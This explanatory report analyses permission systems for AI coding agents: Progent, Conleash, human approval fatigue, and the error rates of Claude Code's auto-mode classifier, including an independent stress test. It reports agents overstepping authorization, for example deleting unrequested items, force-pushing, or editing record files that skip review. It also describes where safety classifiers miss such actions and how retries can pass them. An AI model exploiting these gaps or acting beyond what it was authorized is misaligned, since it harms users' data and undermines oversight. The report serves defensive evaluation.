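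A policy change needs approval, from the user or from a fixed setting, unless the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. Permissions can therefore shrink without the user's involvement but need a decision to expand, which is the reverse of what usually happens with saved exceptions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, its use cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but Progent also reduced successful attacks on agents that used other models.

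These results don't depend on a careful user, because the system automatically approved every proposed expansion. Most of the protection came from the narrow initial policy, which on its own reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A simpler defense chose whole tools for each task without restricting their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks and interfered more with legitimate work, because it had to either block a tool the task needed or allow every use of it.

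When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few changes to approve, but they also had to check a new initial policy for every task. However, a reviewer in an attack test has more reason to read carefully than a user in the middle of other work.

Progent shifts much of the upkeep from the user to a model, which can make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees hold only if the policies are complete and correct, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. It adds that malicious content in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver can detect the loosening, but someone still has to refuse the change. Michael and Roesner credit Progent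 with formal rules and a fixed procedure for enforcing them, but don't count it among the proposals that spare users effort.

Wang and colleagues cite a finding that model-written rules in another system, AgentSpec, covered only 70.96% of the necessary restrictions. A gap in a list of restrictions may let a harmful action go ahead, but Progent blocks whatever its rules don't allow, so a gap in its allow rules stops a harmless action instead. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers avoided some of these false positives by permanently allowing tools that only read non-sensitive information.

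### Conleash: approvals with limits

Progent writes new rules for each task, whereas Conleash narrows the user's own approvals. Conleash works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connection to outside services such as email and file storage. Wide rules are hard to avoid for these tools. When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any MCP tool rule with parentheses, where a shell rule would specify the command. An allow rule for an email tool therefore covers every recipient and every attachment.

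*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes each tool call by four properties: where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or writing. The values of each property are ordered from narrower to wider. For example, a single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole project. Conleash reuses an approval only if the new call stays within the approved limits on all four properties. It can also tie the approval to a specific folder or recipient.

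Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. The user can allow the search for one file or for the whole folder. If the user allows the whole folder, later searches there run without a prompt. A search of the user's home directory prompts the user again, and they can widen the limit or refuse. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, and Conleash translates these into rules that no approval overrides.

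Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls. It allowed 98.3% of the calls that were within the user's approvals and stopped 99.4% of those that went beyond them or broke a prohibition. The researchers built the test themselves, generating the sequences with a language model and then reviewing them, so the figures measure how well Conleash applies its own definitions under controlled conditions.

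Another test of Conleash replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond an earlier approval. Conleash detected 278 of them. A permanent approval for a whole tool detected none, because it covers every later call to that tool. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six of the 291. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the user has approved something similar, so this comparison is weak evidence of which system prevents more harm.

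A call can exceed an earlier approval and still be what the user wants. One of the 291 such calls deleted a folder in a different project, which would be serious if the user hadn't intended it, but others may have been routine. Every harmless one that Conleash stops is a false positive in the sense used here. Conleash stopped 278 calls in 50 sessions, so users would have been interrupted between five and six times per session on average. That is far less often than if they were asked about each of the roughly 29 calls in a session, but much more often than after a permanent approval.

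Conleash also makes avoidable mistakes because it relies on a language model to determine the four properties. If the model classifies a call more strictly than a similar one that the user approved earlier, Conleash asks again unnecessarily. This happened mainly in tasks that combined several services. Conleash handled 85% of harmless sequences involving several services without an error, compared with 100% of those involving one. Its rules also can't express some prohibitions. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because it couldn't distinguish internal from external email addresses.

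Sixteen people compared Conleash with ordinary prompts, and fifteen preferred Conleash. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean less protection, because Conleash's approvals were narrower, but users would build up saved rules faster and eventually have to review more of them. In this study, the saved limits covered 41.9% of tool calls, which ran without a prompt.

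Classification is the slowest part of Conleash, as the language model takes 4.69 seconds per call, while the check against the rules takes about 8 milliseconds. Classifying the 200 commands in the invented example would add almost 16 minutes of waiting a day. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance could remove most of the delay. That would help most with calls that an agent repeats and least with new ones.

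## Whether people notice the dangerous request: an experiment with 1,053 testers

Every rule system described so far leaves some requests for the user to approve or deny, which protects the user only if they deny the harmful ones. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment on how often people deny harmful requests.

The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

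The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
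|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize as dangerous. So a person who reviewed only the requests a classifier had allowed would probably catch few of its mistakes, unless they read much more closely than these testers did.

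The experiment measured only false negatives, so a reviewer who refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The nearest figure comes from real use, where Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at a similar rate, they refused the dangerous one four to five times as often, so they weren't approving entirely at random.

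### How far the result applies

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The setup is a larger source of doubt. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and approving quickly was the easiest way to finish a paid task. A developer whose agent can reach a production database has more reason to read requests before approving them. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

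Unfamiliar surroundings could also have affected the result. In their own project, developers know which folders they can delete and which server holds customer data. The testers may have had less of this knowledge to help them judge a strange command.

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and used it to justify a change to its product. It hasn't published the dangerous commands, the testers' instructions or the individual results. Anthropic also decided what counted as clearly dangerous and wrote the classifier's criteria, so the commands may have been of a kind the classifier was built to catch. Real overreach is often less obvious. Anthropic explains that an agent that goes too far can look as if it is solving the user's problem sensibly, which probably makes the request harder for both people and classifiers to recognize.

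People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 instances of overreach and refused the other 60% or so. The tasks and actions were different, so both results may be right, but the gap is too large to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human attention.

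Anthropic also assumes in its advice that some people do better. It describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action by hand, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The published results don't separate careful testers from careless ones, so they can't show how much protection careful review provides.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

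Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and research on older kinds of warnings makes it plausible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of permission requests, summarizes that research. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that Android users paid limited attention to app permissions and often didn't understand them. Vance and colleagues found that habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, can reduce attention to security warnings. A large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how a warning is presented also affects how people respond, so repetition isn't the only influence.

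However, a browser shows a security warning when it detects a possible problem, while a coding agent also asks permission for routine work. Habituation could therefore be stronger with agents, but the earlier studies didn't test this.

Long sessions may also differ from short ones in ways unrelated to fatigue. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so more of them may reach the fiftieth. After 50 harmless requests, even an alert person has reason to expect another harmless one. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

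The late group was also fairly small. The overall refusal rate was 13.6%, so if rates in the middle of sessions lay between 17% and 5%, at most about 28% of the testers were in the late group. That is roughly 300 people, of whom about 15 refused.

If the number of prompts does cause the fall, it is a strong argument for saving exceptions. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and m, as before, the share of harmful actions that exceptions cover. The user then stops this share of all harmful actions:

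**share stopped by the user = (1 − m) × r**

Without exceptions, a user late in a long session has an r of 5% and stops 5% of harmful actions. If exceptions removed enough harmless prompts to keep r at 17%, they could let through about 70% of harmful actions without a prompt before the user stopped fewer than 5%. This supports Bui's view that saved approvals protect attention. But the calculation compares two weak defenses, since a user with an r of 17% and no exceptions still approves 83% of harmful requests.

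### Why users approve 97% of requests

Approval rates in real use are even higher. Around the launch of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. It took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledged that most requests were probably safe and routine.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness when nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful requests still approves 99.9% of all requests, almost the same as the 100% approved by a user who never reads the prompts.

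At that base rate, harmful requests could make up at most a thirtieth of the 3% that users refuse. Most refusals would have to be for other reasons, such as the user disliking the agent's approach. A survey of 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. Asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason. Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

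Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude proposes how to carry out a task. Even equally attentive users would reject more plans than commands, because a plan contains many choices that someone might want to change and a request to run the tests contains almost none. Users may well read plans more closely too.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. It means the share of refusals fell by more than half, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. To measure attention directly, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous.

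### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

A browser game provides such data on a much larger scale. The player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock, and the game freezes for a few seconds after each mistake. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), a post on the blog Scale X, reports results from more than 40,000 rounds with 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three.

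How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Erasing the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | Installing a package with a misleading name | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

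Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The command runs the project's "analyze" script, which in the game also sent data to an outside server. Players could read the full script in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran foreign code.

Users who don't know what a script contains can't judge the command that starts it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same difficulty with `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information; some involved both. The reports don't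 show how often prompts prevented damage, because users who refuse a bad command have little to report.

The game also recorded false positives. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a common way to clear old build files, 45% of the time, and a change to an internal package source 59% of the time. Wauters chose these examples because players blocked them so often, so these rates are not the average for safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

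Some of the game's labels are debatable. It counted a command that displays the user's shell settings as a threat because many developers keep passwords there, but the command is harmless for developers who don't. About 46% of players approved it.

Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands of a round and rose again toward the end. The rise could be an early sign of fatigue, but Wauters notes that players may also have rushed as the clock ran down. Rounds averaged about ten decisions, too few to reproduce the long sessions in Anthropic's experiment.

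### Why rare threats are easier to miss

Players in the game caught far more threats than Anthropic's testers, but they also encountered far more of them. The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare, would predict this difference. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in their study, the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

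The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

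Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a target from everything else (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they need before they report one (the criterion, c). Both follow from the hit rate H, which is 1 − FNR, and the false alarm rate F, which is the FPR:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses about 11% of threats and wrongly refuses about 11% of harmless requests. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the reviewer misses 31% and wrongly refuses only 2%, although their ability to tell threats from harmless requests hasn't changed.

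*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that when targets were rare, people required much more evidence to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable. With a base rate b, a reviewer who wants to minimize total cost should refuse a request only if the evidence favors "harmful" over "harmless" by more than this ratio:

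**(1 − b) / b × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a missed threat)**

If both errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1 when half the requests are harmful and 999 when one in a thousand is. If a missed threat is a thousand times as bad as a needless refusal, the ratio is about 1 when one request in a thousand is harmful. Users who approve nearly everything are therefore making a mistake only if they underestimate how common harmful commands are or how much damage one could do them.

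Other researchers put more weight on lapses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew they had seen a rare target but had responded too quickly, and could correct the mistake when given the chance. A user who approves a command usually has no such chance, because the command runs immediately. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

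In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect in a setting closer to permission prompts. Participants in a simulated office job handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. The researchers describe a paradox in which people become worse at catching attacks as automatic filters remove more of them.

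Saved exceptions for harmless actions should have the opposite effect, because they raise the harmful share of the remaining prompts, from 0.1% to about 0.9% in the earlier example. Data from a mobile game about airport screening suggest that even such a small change could matter. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found forbidden items 27% of the time when they appeared in less than 0.15% of cases, and 92% of the time when they appeared in more than 1%. But these frequencies are for individual items, not all threats combined, and recognizing a weapon on a screen is different from understanding a command.

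The prevalence effect could also be weaker for permission prompts than for baggage or mammograms, because users seldom learn whether an approval was a mistake unless something breaks. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. In some experiments where people sorted things into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and people applied a category more broadly as it became rarer. Judging a command resembles that kind of sorting.

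Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the Scale X game can settle this, because neither compared groups that differed only in how common the threats were.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Scale X game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| What participants knew | Someone was evaluating them | They had to catch threats |
| What they could lose | Nothing of their own | Points and time |
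| Dangerous requests refused | 13.6% | About two-thirds |

Any of these differences, or the choice of commands, could explain the gap. A proper test would give randomly assigned groups the same dangerous commands among different numbers of harmless ones, as Sawyer and Hancock did with email.

### What users say about their own habits

Users' own accounts suggest that attention varies widely. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

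People probably overstate their care in such surveys. On another question, 70.1% of the same respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read the requests carefully. Some may mean that they look closely only when a request seems risky, as 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. This helps with obvious dangers but not with a command like `npm run analyze`, which doesn't look risky.

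Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. 64% often approved at least one of the seven types this way. That figure is higher partly because it includes people who did so for only one type.

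Respondents who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful with permission prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Reviewing code can't make up for a careless approval, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

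Respondents who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Respondents who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

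Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. The percentages therefore describe these samples better than they describe developers in general.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof of what a user wants, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. This applies directly to saved exceptions. A tool that learned only from approvals would have treated a dangerous command as acceptable because 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved it.

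## Tuning an automatic reviewer: Claude Code's auto mode

A permission classifier like the one in auto mode can make the same two errors as a user who answers prompts, but its developer can measure both and adjust the balance between them. Most published figures on auto mode's accuracy come from Anthropic, and an independent test on harder cases found much higher error rates.

### The order of checks

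Claude Code lets most tool calls through without consulting the classifier. It first applies the user's own rules, except the broadest allow rules, and allows built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. It then allows edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files, because users can review the edits later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

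The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a tool call, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage can release a flagged call, but it never reviews a call the filter let through.

Both stages read the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and it removes tool results because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

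Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of real overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instructions as if they were a user's request, so everything in them would seem authorized. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare that task with what the user wrote.

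### What the second stage changes

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. It measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured false negatives on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places where it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless calls stopped | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
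|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because a call has to fail both stages before Claude Code blocks it, the combined rates follow from the rates of each stage:

**FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂**

**FNR = FNR₁ + (1 − FNR₁) × FNR₂**

Solving these for the second stage gives an FPR₂ of about 5% and an FNR₂ of about 11%. The second stage therefore releases about 95% of the harmless calls it reviews and about 11% of the harmful ones.

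Anthropic could have reduced false positives without a second stage by making the filter less cautious, but the filter would then have missed more overreach. Signal detection theory suggests that a filter adjusted to stop only 0.4% of harmless calls would have missed roughly 41% of the overreach, compared with 17% for the two stages. This estimate assumes that the evidence for harmless and harmful calls follows two normal curves of equal spread. If so, the second stage is not just more lenient than the filter but also better at distinguishing harmful calls from harmless ones.

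The 17% is uncertain because it probably represents nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain the figure.

The way the company found the 52 cases could also bias the result. It took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

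The 0.4% figure has a much narrower margin of error, roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. However, Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the stopped calls were harmless, or whether the 10,000 calls included those that normally skip the classifier. If they did, the false positive rate among the calls the classifier reviews would be higher. Anthropic's employees may also work in ways that suit a classifier their company designed.

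### A thousand actions, two of them harmful

The base-rate formula shows what these rates mean for the person who handles the stopped actions. Suppose two of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. This rate is assumed because Anthropic has published no base rate with these results.

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped | 85 | 4 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1.9 | 1.7 |
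| Harmful actions let through | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Share of stopped actions that are harmful | 2% | 29% |

With the filter alone, 98% of the stops would be mistakes, and anyone reviewing them would soon expect every stop to be a mistake. Adding the second stage would lower the share of mistakes to just over two-thirds.

The uncertainty about the 17% miss rate hardly affects the share of stopped actions that are harmful. If the true miss rate were 9% or 30%, that share would still be between 26% and 31%. But the number of harmful actions that get through would vary more than threefold, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per thousand actions. The share depends much more on how common harmful actions are. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, just 2% of stopped actions would be harmful, even with both stages.

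In this example, the second stage avoids about 81 needless stops per thousand actions but lets through 0.2 more harmful actions, or one for every 390 needless stops avoided. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless stop is.

### What happens after a refusal

A false positive in auto mode usually has no direct effect on the user. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, normally with the name of the rule the action broke, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It is instructed to respect the boundary and not to look for a way around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative.

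If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these limits.

The limits give Anthropic a reason to keep the false positive rate low, even though each false positive does little harm. An agent would reach twenty refusals after about 235 harmless actions at the filter's rate of 8.5%, and after 5,000 at 0.4%. If refusals take only a few seconds each, however, 390 of them might take less time than repairing a damaged production database, so a more cautious setting could be the better choice for work on such systems.

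False positives also tend to cluster, so three in a row happen more often than one would calculate from the average rate. If the classifier has no information that a server belongs to the company, it will keep blocking an agent that has to upload files there and retries. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure.

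If a refused action really was harmful, allowing retries is risky because the agent could propose it again in another form. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, since the classifier will often recognize the same danger again and the agent has instructions to choose a safer path. Anthropic's error rates are for single actions, so they don't measure how often a refused action eventually goes ahead.

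In March, Claude Code shut down if it reached either limit while running unattended. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now blocks the action and keeps working. This avoids losing a long task to a few false positives, but repeated refusals no longer stop an unattended agent.

Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a system in which, as Vorwerck describes it, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Every false positive in that system interrupted somebody. Auto mode remains usable despite some errors that would have made the Nuro prototype tiresome to use.

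Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto since mid-May contained a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless refusal, so false positives alone could account for the reported 10%.

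### Exceptions and prohibitions in ordinary language

Users who keep getting the same false positive can write an exception for the classifier. Unlike an allow rule, which matches the text of a command, this exception is a sentence the classifier interprets. Anthropic provides four lists for such sentences. One describes the user's environment, such as which code repositories and storage locations their company owns. The others contain soft denials, exceptions to those denials, and hard denials.

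A soft denial blocks an action unless an exception covers it or the user has explicitly asked for it. For example, a soft denial covers force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared code branch. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. A hard denial applies regardless of exceptions or requests. The built-in one forbids sending private data to untrusted places, and a user who still wants to send it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

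| | How it recognizes an action | Can an exception or explicit request lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft denial | The classifier interprets a sentence | Yes |
| Hard denial | The classifier interprets a sentence | No |
| Deny rule | Claude Code compares the command with a pattern | No |

A deny rule misses an action it is meant to block if the command is written differently. A hard denial can cover many such variations, but only if the classifier recognizes that the action falls under it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in an organization's managed settings. Claude Code checks that rule before it calls the classifier.

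Some teams have added their own prohibitions. Engineers at Nuro use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete folders and their contents. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Exceptions written in ordinary language can be too broad, just as allow rules can. Their breadth is also harder to determine, because nobody can list every action a classifier will accept under them. Progent could prove whether a new policy allowed more than the old one, but no such proof exists for ordinary language. Claude Code has a weaker check, a command that uses a model to look for ambiguous or redundant entries.

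If a user lists a storage location as trusted, the agent may send data there, but the entry doesn't permit it to delete data stored there. Anthropic says the only list most organizations need to write is a description of their environment. Describing the environment is safer than adding exceptions to the soft denials, because it corrects the classifier's information and leaves the prohibitions in place.

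Two details of the settings can weaken protection without the user noticing. First, a new list replaces the built-in entries unless it includes a marker that stands for them, so someone who adds one hard denial and forgets the marker removes the built-in rule against sending private data out. Second, exceptions from different settings files combine, so a developer's exception can override a soft denial that the organization wrote.

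After blocking several actions, Claude Code also offers to draft such entries, describing the environment based on the project and on the servers and commands in recent sessions. Users accept or reject the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards. Here too, false positives lead to exceptions, although the draft describes trusted places and doesn't normally approve commands. Once the draft is saved, Claude Code offers to remove certain allow rules, including ones that automatically approve destructive commands.

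In auto mode, commands that match even a narrow allow rule skip the classifier, and they may include an option or file that the user didn't foresee. One setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is active, so that the classifier reviews nearly every shell command. The setting is off by default, and each additional review takes time.

### Approvals that the classifier read too broadly

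In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger that an action would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission.

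This is like approving one script and saving a rule that allows all of Python, except that the classifier makes the mistake separately each time, and there is no saved rule for the user to find and delete.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried made things worse overall. This is hard to fix because people rarely name every step when they give an agent a task, so a classifier that accepted only literal permission would block much of what they want.

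According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block in conversation has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to be overwritten. The approval covers only that action unless the user says it should last. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a prohibition until the user withdraws it. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the prohibition is lost if this removes the message.

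### An independent stress test

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier lacked information about the environment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests, called AmPermBench, covering four routine jobs: canceling computing tasks, deleting stored files, deleting code branches and restarting services.

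Each request had a clear general aim but left some detail open, such as which items the agent should change. The researchers decided in advance which items the agent was authorized to touch, which in one case was only one of five computing tasks with similar names. They also varied how specific the request was, how many items it concerned, and whether the items belonged to a test system or a production system.

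The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 unauthorized ones, auto mode let 115 through, or 81.0%. It also stopped 22 of the 111 authorized actions, or 19.8%. The published percentages imply the following breakdown:

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized, reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 |
| Unauthorized, skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 |
| Authorized, reviewed by the classifier | 22 | 47 |
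| Authorized, skipped the classifier | 0 | 42 |

Auto mode stopped 19.0% of unauthorized actions and 19.8% of authorized ones, so on these tasks a stop gave no indication that an action was unauthorized. The classifier stopped similar shares of the actions it reviewed, 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones.

On production systems, the share of unauthorized actions the classifier let through fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorized actions it stopped rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. In signal detection terms, the classifier blocked actions on less evidence but didn't get better at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. Many of the false positives were authorized restarts of production services, which the agent then retried one by one.

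Ji and colleagues also found that the classifier was more likely to catch operations on many items than operations on a single wrong item. They suggest that it reacts to the scale of an action and doesn't check whether the target was authorized. It could hardly check this in many of these cases, because Claude Code removes the tool results that would show who owns the item. The pattern is uncertain, though, because the larger operations also involved a different mix of tasks.

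The 93 actions that skipped the classifier were file edits. When the agent couldn't find the program it expected to use, it often edited the file where the test system kept its records. Claude Code allowed these edits because the file was in the project folder. Of the 78 unauthorized actions that got through in the file-deletion task, 49 happened this way. The agent used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to avoid review.

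In an ordinary software project, a developer can examine and reverse such edits. But if a file controls a running system, an edit may take effect before anyone looks at it. According to the current documentation, auto mode still exempts most edits in the working directory from review. It blocks some other actions from the test by default, such as changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named.

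The test used only one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request only once, in an artificial environment in April 2026. Another Claude model judged which actions were authorized, but its judgments agreed well with a human check of 50 actions. Changing all six disputed judgments would lower the 81.0% figure only to 79.6%.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The 81.0% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workloads. AmPermBench tests cases where authorization is hard to determine, while much real overreach may be easier to identify. The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Most of the 10,000 calls from Anthropic's employees were probably routine, while every authorized action in AmPermBench resembled an unauthorized one.

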